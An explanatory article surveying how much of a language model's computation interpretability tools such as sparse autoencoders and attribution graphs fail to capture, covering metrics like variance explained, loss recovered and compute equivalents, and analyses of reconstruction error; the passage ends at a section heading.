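# How much of a neural network's computation interpretability tools miss

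## What does it mean for part of a model's computation to be invisible?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far.

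The company that runs a model can print every weight (the numbers set by training) and record every intermediate value the model computes on a given input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has this much access to a biological mind, or this much control over one. Yet *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls the billions of computations behind each word inscrutable to the model's developers. It adds that Anthropic's own method captured only a fraction of the total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

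The two facts are compatible because having a network's numbers is different from having an explanation of them that a person can follow. Part of a computation is invisible in this sense when its numbers are available but no available description accounts for them. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer, the type of network that underlies modern language models, that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. A person would probably add and carry. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which involves combining waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though they could read every weight.

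### One prompt, from start to finish

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". Intuitively, this takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. An interpretability tool should reveal whether the model takes those steps, and where.

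The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that all the layers read from and write to.

A layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the final word "is" can pick up something from "Dallas" and "capital". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, using a bank of simple units, the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving aside a rescaling step, in two lines, where h is the residual stream:

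h′ = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. In the first layer, the activation at "Dallas" encodes little more than which token is there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at "is" by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

### Features and superposition

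Somewhere in between, the model may represent "Texas". Looking for a neuron that responds only to Texas will probably fail, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, have the same problem, and Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

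Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one property or concept. The further an activation extends along the "Texas" direction, the more strongly the concept of Texas is present. On this view, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. The view has known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also allow that some of a model's concepts may have no natural description in human terms, which would be a problem for any tool whose output is words.

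Finding the directions is hard because there may be more of them than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of a thousand dimensions holds only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can store extra features in directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the features stored in overlapping directions.

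A network can store two features in a single number if they rarely occur together, using positive values for the first and negative values for the second. A readout that keeps positive values and discards negative ones recovers the first feature except when both are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for two features in one dimension, a nonlinear readout of this kind recovers nearly all of the variation in both as they become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

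Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. But if it holds, researchers can't read a network's features directly from its neurons and have to estimate them.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known way of doing so. It is a small separate network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, multiplies it by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets negative results to zero, which gives a strength f for each of a very large number of units, the latents. The decoder holds one learned direction d per latent and rebuilds the activation from them, starting from a constant vector b:

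x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts both halves, over a great many activations, to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, which is the original activation minus the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes every latent in use, which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ makes the list of active latents shorter but the copy less accurate. An SAE leaves something out partly by design, since a perfect copy that used thousands of latents at once would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

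Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. To label a latent, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and proposes a description. The team used this method to identify a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. They acknowledged that they had no principled way to set the trade-off between error and sparsity, because they wanted interpretability and the training objective is only a proxy for it.

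### Lists, diagrams and text

An SAE turns an activation into a list of features, each with a strength. For the activation at "is" in the Dallas prompt, the list might include "Texas", "capital cities" and dozens of others.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by training a cross-layer transcoder and tracing how its features influence one another. The transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the outputs of the model's MLPs, and its features can write to several later layers. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". The full graph also contains error nodes, which represent the part of the MLP outputs that the features fail to capture.

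Other tools produce text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in prose, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that prose alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a ranked list of words that the activation would make the model more likely to say, on average over many contexts.

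### How a summary can miss something

In the simplest case, an SAE has no latent for a concept, so it cannot list that concept, and whatever the concept contributed to the activation ends up in the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They also thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

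In an attribution graph, the same gap appears as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-searching malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from. A poor result was to be expected, because the prompt was unlike the text the transcoder was trained on. This kind of gap can at least be measured by comparing the original activation with the transcoder's copy.

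Misdescription is harder to catch. An NLA can confabulate, producing claims that are plausible but false. For example, it may describe a passage about a historical dynasty as naming a particular king when the passage does not. Feature labels have a milder version of this problem. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, so its one-word label is too broad.

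Diagrams can also show the wrong steps, because a transcoder that has learned to match the MLPs' outputs may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another through the layers. The cross-layer transcoder gathered the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the graph no longer showed this reinforcement. If the model does reinforce these features through its layers, the shorter graph is unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the steps the model took, and not only its output.

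A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a tool has captured the model's computation, so researchers have to test its account by intervening on the model. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features that they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step of identifying the state, but it doesn't show how much other computation contributed. The attribution graph for this case also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips the state.

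Finally, some of the computation may fall outside what a tool covers. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues cover one layer, halfway up the model. An NLA also reads a single layer, and the basic J-lens has entries only for concepts that fit in one token. Even a perfect copy of a middle-layer activation would not show what the later layers do with it.

Attention is the largest gap of this sort in attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues treat the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, as given. Their graphs therefore show what information moved but not why. For example, the model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes this answer to the earlier "Sally", but omits the interesting part, that attention selected this token because it came after "Aunt". Similarly,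 when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the tokens after option B, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The team found many prompts for which this gap made its graphs essentially useless.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* later addressed this gap with ACC++, a method that searches for the signals that cause an attention head to link one token to another. Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when it is asked a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answered a question about a familiar name therefore has to include the suppressed "can't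 answer" features.

### A fraction of what?

The fraction of a model's computation that a developer reports seeing depends on what counts as the whole. Researchers can measure the share of the activations' variance (how much they differ from their average) that a summary of them reproduces. They can also measure how well the model still predicts text when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Other options are to count the steps of a mechanism that an explanation includes, or the behaviours for which researchers have any explanation.

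Even researchers in the same programme measure the invisible part of a computation in different ways, and no formula converts one of their figures into another. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder. The altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on half of a set of prompts, chosen so that the original was right but not very confident. On one representative prompt, a graph drawn with a transcoder of the same size scored 0.80 on a measure of influence that gives partial credit and 0.61 on a stricter one. Lindsey and colleagues instead counted the prompts on which they gained satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were about a quarter of those they tried. They report that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

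Variance explained gives more weight to larger activity, which may not be what determines the answer. On addition problems, Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the active features only mark the text as mathematical, and that many others raise the probability of producing numbers in general. The model needs both kinds, but a summary containing only these features could cover much of the activity and leave out how the model arrived at the particular sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore separates measures of representation, such as variance explained, from measures of mechanism, such as the effect of ablation (removing a component to see what the model can no longer do). It also warns that a simplified explanation may omit variables that matter only on rare inputs. Such an omission would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

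*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every interpretability method as a surrogate, a simpler model used in place of the real one to answer a certain kind of question. On this view, each kind of question has its own measure of error, so there is no common scale for comparing a list of features with a paragraph of text until someone chooses the question.

Some of the totals are also unknown. The totals for variance and predictive performance are known, because researchers have the original activations and can run the original model. But nobody knows how many features a large model has. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate for the model they studied, and no way of telling when they had found every feature. The number of steps in a complete mechanism is no better known. A count of behaviours depends on which prompts the researchers try and what they accept as an explanation.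 Lindsey and colleagues cautioned that their figure of a quarter was difficult to quantify precisely.

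## How is the unexplained part measured?

The two usual measures of what an SAE leaves out are the variance it fails to explain and the damage to the model's predictions. The damage can look small or large depending on the scale. For example, one SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.2% on one scale and about 10% on another.

### Variance explained

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares a summary's error with the error of a summary that ignores the input and always returns the average activation:

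FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

x and x̂ are the original and rebuilt activations, x̄ is the average activation, and both means are taken over many tokens. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than the average scores 0. Many papers report only the fraction on the right and call it the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or the normalized mean squared error. According to Shi and colleagues, the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 35%.

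Because the formula squares every difference, a feature whose strength varies ten times as much as another's counts a hundred times as much. Suppose an activation contains only two features, in perpendicular directions. One tracks how formal the text is and has a variance of 99. The other has a variance of 1, and the model refuses a request whenever this feature is well above its average. A summary that reproduces the formality feature exactly, but always gives the average for the refusal feature, has a mean squared error of 1. The total variance is 100, so the FVE is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99, yet a model running on this summary would never refuse anything. If the summary reproduced only the refusal feature, its FVE would be 0.01, but the model would still refuse the same requests as it did with the original activation.

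Real models can come surprisingly close to this. In many of them, a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions, known as massive activations, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this direction flatters an SAE. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then nearly all the error lies elsewhere, and

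FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

At the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, one dominant direction accounted for about 99.9% of the variance. The sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. That 33% is roughly 890 times the reported fraction of variance unexplained.

Qwen-2.5-7B is an extreme case. For the public SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, released with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the FVU outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the total FVU. The dominant direction still matters, because models use massive activations to control attention. But an SAE needs very little of its capacity to reproduce one direction, so a score of 99.96% gives almost no information about how well it reproduces the other directions. Delisle and Tan therefore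 removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the other directions by a third but still left more than a fifth of their variance unexplained.

A model doesn't necessarily use a direction just because its activations vary a lot along it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024), who replaced the value along the highest-variance direction at one site with values from other inputs. This had no effect on the model's behaviour, except at the first position of the text. An ordinary SAE nevertheless used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

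### Loss recovered

Researchers can instead run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with its rebuilt version, and let the later layers continue from there. They then measure the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%.

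If splicing raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, the added loss is 0.2. It is hard to tell from this number alone whether the copy is good or bad. Researchers therefore often compare it with the damage from removing the activation's information altogether:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_spliced) / (L_removed − L_original)

Loss recovered depends on how the activation is removed. In zero-ablation, researchers set every number in the activation to zero. This might raise the loss to 12, which is worse than guessing at random among 100,000 tokens (a loss of 11.5). Loss recovered is then (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0) = 98%. In mean-ablation, they replace the activation with its average, which typically does less damage. If the loss rises only to 4, loss recovered for the same SAE and model is (4 − 2.2)/(4 − 2.0) = 90%, so the part that appears to be missing grows from 2% to 10%.

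Researchers use both baselines. A widely used benchmark and the formula in *Aligned Training* (2026) use zero-ablation. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues argue for mean-ablation. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues object to zero-ablation of the residual stream because it damages the model so much that even a very poor explanation gets a high score.

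SAEs that score near the top of the scale are also hard to tell apart by their scores. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 99.7%. Both used at least 1,700 latents on an average token, which is a lot for a person to read.

McDougall and colleagues report the added loss itself, which avoids choosing a baseline. This is probably the best practice, since readers can then apply any baseline they like, but they still can't judge how bad an added loss of 0.2 is in absolute terms.

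### Added loss as training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a more natural measure, the amount of compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the spliced one. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute.

For illustration, suppose that loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, so that L is proportional to C^(−0.05). The compute that corresponds to the spliced model, as a share of the original, is then

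(L_original / L_spliced)^(1/0.05) = (2.0/2.2)^20 ≈ 0.15

With the SAE that recovered 98% or 90% of the loss, the model predicts text about as well as a model trained with 15% of the compute.

The conversion is sensitive to the assumed curve. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used pure power laws, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) added a constant floor below which the loss can't fall. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) sets out the two approaches. With a floor of 1.0 and the same exponent, the distance to the floor grows from 1.0 to 1.2, and the answer drops to (1.0/1.2)^20, or under 3%. But at a loss of 2.0, this curve is only half as steep as the pure power law. Doubling its exponent to 0.1 makes the slopes equal there and brings the answer back up to 16%. So for a small added loss, the answer depends mostly on how fast the model was still improving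 near the end of training, which researchers have to measure in real training runs.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied this measure to GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million latents that read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By the zero-ablation measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss increase caused by setting those activations to zero.

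The 10% is a share of training compute, not the share of GPT-4's computation that the SAE captured. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can do much of what the full model does, and under the illustrative law its loss would be only 12% higher. The figure also concerns only one layer. Still, by this measure, replacing the original with the SAE's copy removed improvements that had taken OpenAI 90% of the training compute to achieve.

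GPT-4 is now an old model, but hardly anyone has repeated the measurement on newer ones. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues reported figures of this kind in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and the GPT-4 result was the only earlier one they knew of. Their model is tiny, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weights, rather than its activations, into about 10,000 simple pieces that the model uses, of which about 205 matter at an average position. They did not need to assume a scaling law, because they could look up the point in the model's own training run at which it had the same loss.

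| What they kept of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All the pieces, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some importance for the token | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase of about 0.01 in the loss is already equivalent to removing nearly a fifth of the training compute, because the model was improving very slowly by the end of its training. The last two rows are the relevant ones for a reader who wants a short explanation, because they keep only the pieces that such an explanation would mention. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their results favourable next to the 10% for GPT-4, since they replaced a whole model rather than one layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models used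 their training compute with similar efficiency. If developers train a model far beyond the efficient point, its loss curve flattens, and the same added loss then corresponds to a much larger reduction in compute.

### What the averages hide

FVE, loss recovered and the compute equivalent are all averages, so a failure on rare inputs barely changes them. Suppose a model has a special behaviour on one token in 100,000, and a summary completely destroys it, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.00005. No researcher would notice a change from 2.0 to 2.00005, and the compute equivalent would fall by only about a twentieth of a percent.

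This also limits how well loss recovered accounts for small but decisive directions. It improves on FVE because a model without its refusal feature will give refusals too little probability, so its loss will rise wherever the test text contains a refusal. But the text may contain hardly any. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs for the instruction-following versions of Qwen3 and measured their added loss on educational web pages. Such pages probably include few refusals, so a low added loss would be weak evidence that these SAEs preserve whatever makes the model refuse. The paper also includes a more direct check, a separate test of whether latents could steer the model towards refusing.

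A third problem appears when researchers replace several layers at once. Each replacement then receives activations that earlier replacements have already distorted, unlike anything it saw in training, and the errors can build up. The GPT-4 figure involves no such build-up, as it concerns one layer. FVE can leave it out even when a tool covers the whole model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, and it left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. They computed this by giving the transcoder the model's true activations at every layer. The result doesn't say how the model would behave if it had to run on the transcoder's outputs from start to finish. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement of all the MLPs in their 18-layer model, described earlier, was a test of that kind. (Diagrams of a computation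 have scores of their own, which a later section covers.)

None of these measures can show whether a person would understand the latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild any activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate latent for every possible activation. This SAE would have an FVE of 1 even though it explained nothing.

Milder versions of this occur in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations, each made by adding together a few of 3,200 known feature directions. Three kinds explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. In one setting, a fourth kind recovered nearly all of them. The artificial features were random directions without the correlations that real concepts have, so the failure rate may not carry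 over to language models. Still, the experiment shows that a sparse summary can explain a fairly high fraction of the variance without finding the right features.

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the random starting point, and picked out the 50 latents in each that mattered most to the model's predictions. Only 6.4% of these had a close match in another run. When they added a penalty on the size of the latents' activations, the share rose to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%. Comparing the SAEs on those two measures alone would not have shown how much more consistent the important latents had become across runs.

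Another test by Gao and colleagues comes closest to measuring understanding directly. For each latent in a GPT-2 SAE, they generated a short description made of word patterns that should activate it. They then ran the model on latent strengths predicted from these descriptions instead of the real ones. At best, the model did better than a program that predicts each token from the previous one alone, but most of what the SAE had captured was lost. Word patterns are crude descriptions, chosen because testing them takes little compute, so better descriptions would probably preserve more. The design is sound, though, and the loss it measures includes everything that a reader can't reconstruct from the explanations.

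### When two figures are comparable

McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Even when two papers use the same measure, differences in set-up can easily affect the results more than any difference between the tools.

The unexplained share can vary widely between layers, so a figure from a single layer can mislead. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active latents, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last.

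The site within a layer also matters. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream added more loss than SAEs on the outputs of attention or the MLPs, even though the unexplained variance was roughly the same. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything the later layers receive, whereas a bad copy of one MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact. But He and colleagues found that attention outputs were the worst site in Qwen3-1.7B, so the ranking doesn't hold for every model. An FVU of 27% for a transcoder also isn't equivalent to an FVU of 27% for an SAE, because a transcoder imitates an MLP while an SAE copies an activation.

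Normalization can also change FVE. Multiplying every activation by the same constant has no effect, because the constant cancels out. But rescaling each activation separately to a length of 1, as Gao and colleagues did, prevents a few tokens with massive activations from dominating the total. Dropping those tokens has a similar effect. Zhuo and colleagues discarded any token whose activation was more than 20 times the average size at some layer, and nearly all of these were the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan report that leaving out the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%, so excluding first tokens is not a reliable fix.

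The text corpus has to match too. The single-domain SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models, presumably because text from one domain requires fewer features. Passage length may also matter. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour, while McDougall and colleagues evaluated on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

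Then there is sparsity, the number of latents that may be active at once. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the unexplained variance at their chosen layer of the GPT-4 family, with n latents in total and k active:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

For an SAE with 131,072 latents, this formula gives about 42% unexplained when 32 are active and about 27% when 512 are. The second term doesn't depend on n, so if the formula holds for much larger SAEs, adding latents would never reduce the unexplained part below that term. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that the original fit covered only a single layer.

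Matching sparsity is especially important because FVE and added loss can respond to it differently. When Gao et al. held the number of active latents fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, squared error and added loss rose and fell together along a smooth curve. He et al. kept the size fixed and compared SAEs with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. FVE hardly changed, but added loss was generally lower with the target of 160.

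## What is in the part that sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild?

An SAE's reconstruction error is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation it comes from, so researchers can analyse it directly. Some call it dark matter. It could be harmless noise, features that a larger SAE would have found, or something that no small set of features can express. The evidence suggests that it is a mixture, that larger SAEs will remove only part of it, and that the model relies on it.

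### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of the SAE error linear regression could predict. They used public SAEs for three open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and skipped the first 200 or so tokens of each, which are easier to rebuild. This left about 247,000 activations per site. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

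One regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation x. This is a single number, which shows how badly the SAE did on that token but not what it left out. The other regression predicts the whole error vector:

predicted error = Bx + c

Here B is a matrix and c a constant vector. R² scores the predictions the way FVE scores a copy. Across all the SAEs, R² was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the squared length and between 0.15 and 0.72 for the error vector. In their abstract, Engels and colleagues summarize these results by saying that about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (its length) can be predicted.

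Shi and colleagues point out that the "about half" score for the error vector is an average over its coordinates, in which a coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. The formula may therefore predict more or less than half of the error's total variance.

A linear formula works surprisingly well here, and missing features are a natural explanation. Suppose an activation contains a "Texas" feature and a "formal text" feature, in perpendicular directions, and the SAE has a latent only for "Texas". The error is then the part of the activation that lies along the "formal text" direction. If you know that direction, you can calculate the error by projecting the activation onto it, which is a linear operation.

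The length of the error is predictable for a similar reason. If the missing feature is always either off or on at a fixed strength s, it adds 0 or s² to the error's squared length. This contribution is s times the projection, so it is also linear in the activation. For features with varying strengths, the relationship is only approximate.

By contrast, a single linear formula is unlikely to reproduce the SAE's mistakes. If the SAE has a latent for "formal text" but gives it the wrong strength on some inputs, the mistake depends on the encoder's thresholds and on what else is in the activation.

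The SAEs' copies were about 10% shorter than the originals, but this does not fully explain the regression's predictions. If the regression had captured only this difference in length, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error's length from simpler quantities, such as the token's identity, the activation's length and the model's loss. All of these did much worse than the full activation, except the token's identity, which did better in the first few layers.

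### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part of the error linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, meaning something that doesn't fit into a small number of directions. The error then has three sources:

error = missing features + dense part + mistakes introduced by the SAE

On this account, the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of inaccuracies the SAE introduces.

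To check this, they needed activations whose features they already knew, so they used an SAE's copies as stand-ins for real activations. They hid some of the latents to imitate missing features. They also added random noise, either to the activations to imitate a dense part or to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. However, the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions. The interpretation therefore depends on a model's real features being arranged much like the ones SAEs find, which is hard to verify for the features SAEs miss.

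They also compared the two kinds of error in real activations. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they took an SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The new SAEs left 59% of the variance in the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. A language model predicting where a latent would be active from a description of it did about five percentage points better on latents from the linear error. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation.

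These differences are all in the expected direction, but the ones between the new SAEs are small. If the linear error were mostly ordinary features that a bigger SAE would learn, an SAE trained on it would probably explain more than 46% of the variance. Shi and colleagues note that the label "nonlinear" means only that this regression failed to predict that part of the error.

### What larger SAEs would fix

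Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same number of active latents. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, they fitted the following curve, where n is the total number of latents:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

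The formula gives an unexplained variance of 31% for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 22% for one with 64 times as many. Each ninefold increase in latents halves the gap between the unexplained variance and its lower limit of 18.6%. At this layer and level of sparsity, about 60% of the smaller SAE's error would therefore remain however many latents researchers added.

In the smaller SAE, linear and nonlinear error each account for about 15 or 16 of the 31 percentage points. If the nonlinear error stays constant, the linear error falls to about 6 points in the larger SAE and about 3 at the floor. By this rough estimate, most of the remaining error would be nonlinear.

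The floor is an extrapolation beyond the SAE sizes anyone has trained, and Shi and colleagues stress that nobody has proved it exists. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs grew, although fewer SAEs were available there. The error also fell when more latents could be active at once. The floor therefore depends partly on the limit on active latents, and a researcher could lower it by allowing more.

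Larger SAEs also failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying the squared length of a smaller SAE's error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference in size increased. Researchers can therefore use a small SAE to find out where a larger one will do badly. The result also means that the extra latents reduce the error by roughly the same proportion across tokens, instead of mainly helping with the difficult ones. When Engels and colleagues separated the linear and nonlinear error on a sample of 100 tokens, they again found that the linear part shrank with SAE size and the nonlinear part mostly didn't.

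Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain something without sparse structure, which would explain the constant term in their scaling formula. Shi and colleagues report a test of this idea in which SAEs were trained on pure Gaussian noise. Doubling the number of latents reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for real activations from GPT-2. Noise-like content would therefore be very hard for an SAE of any size to learn, but the test doesn't show that real activations contain such content.

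### Rare features

The simplest candidate for the missing content is a feature too rare for the SAE to have learned. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short text naming a concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. A language model described each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

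Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. In the 34-million-latent SAE, researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The SAE's features evidently left out much of the model's information about London.

The rebuilt activations may still have contained information about the other boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a combination of broader features can identify a specific thing, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. A latent for a borough could also have existed outside the top five.

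A concept's frequency in the training text was a good predictor of whether it got its own latent. The team tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In an SAE with N live latents, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared about once in every N tokens, or slightly less often. The 34-million-latent SAE had only about 12 million live latents. The rest were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents.

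(Some of the "dead" latents may have stood for very rare concepts. If a concept appears once in 12 million tokens on average, there is a good chance that a sample of 10 million won't contain it.)

SAEs also recover common features more reliably than rare ones in artificial data. In one setting of the experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, described earlier, some of the known features were much more frequent than others, and the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent ones.

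A larger SAE uses only some of its extra latents to fill these gaps. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, while their largest had eleven more specific ones. Other latents were new, such as a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest SAE. Shi and colleagues describe an attempt by Leask and colleagues (2025) to separate the two effects by transplanting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one that had nothing like them. This reduced the smaller SAE's squared error by about 10%, which suggests that it had been missing something real, but that this accounted for only a modest part of its error.

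### Signals that are almost always on

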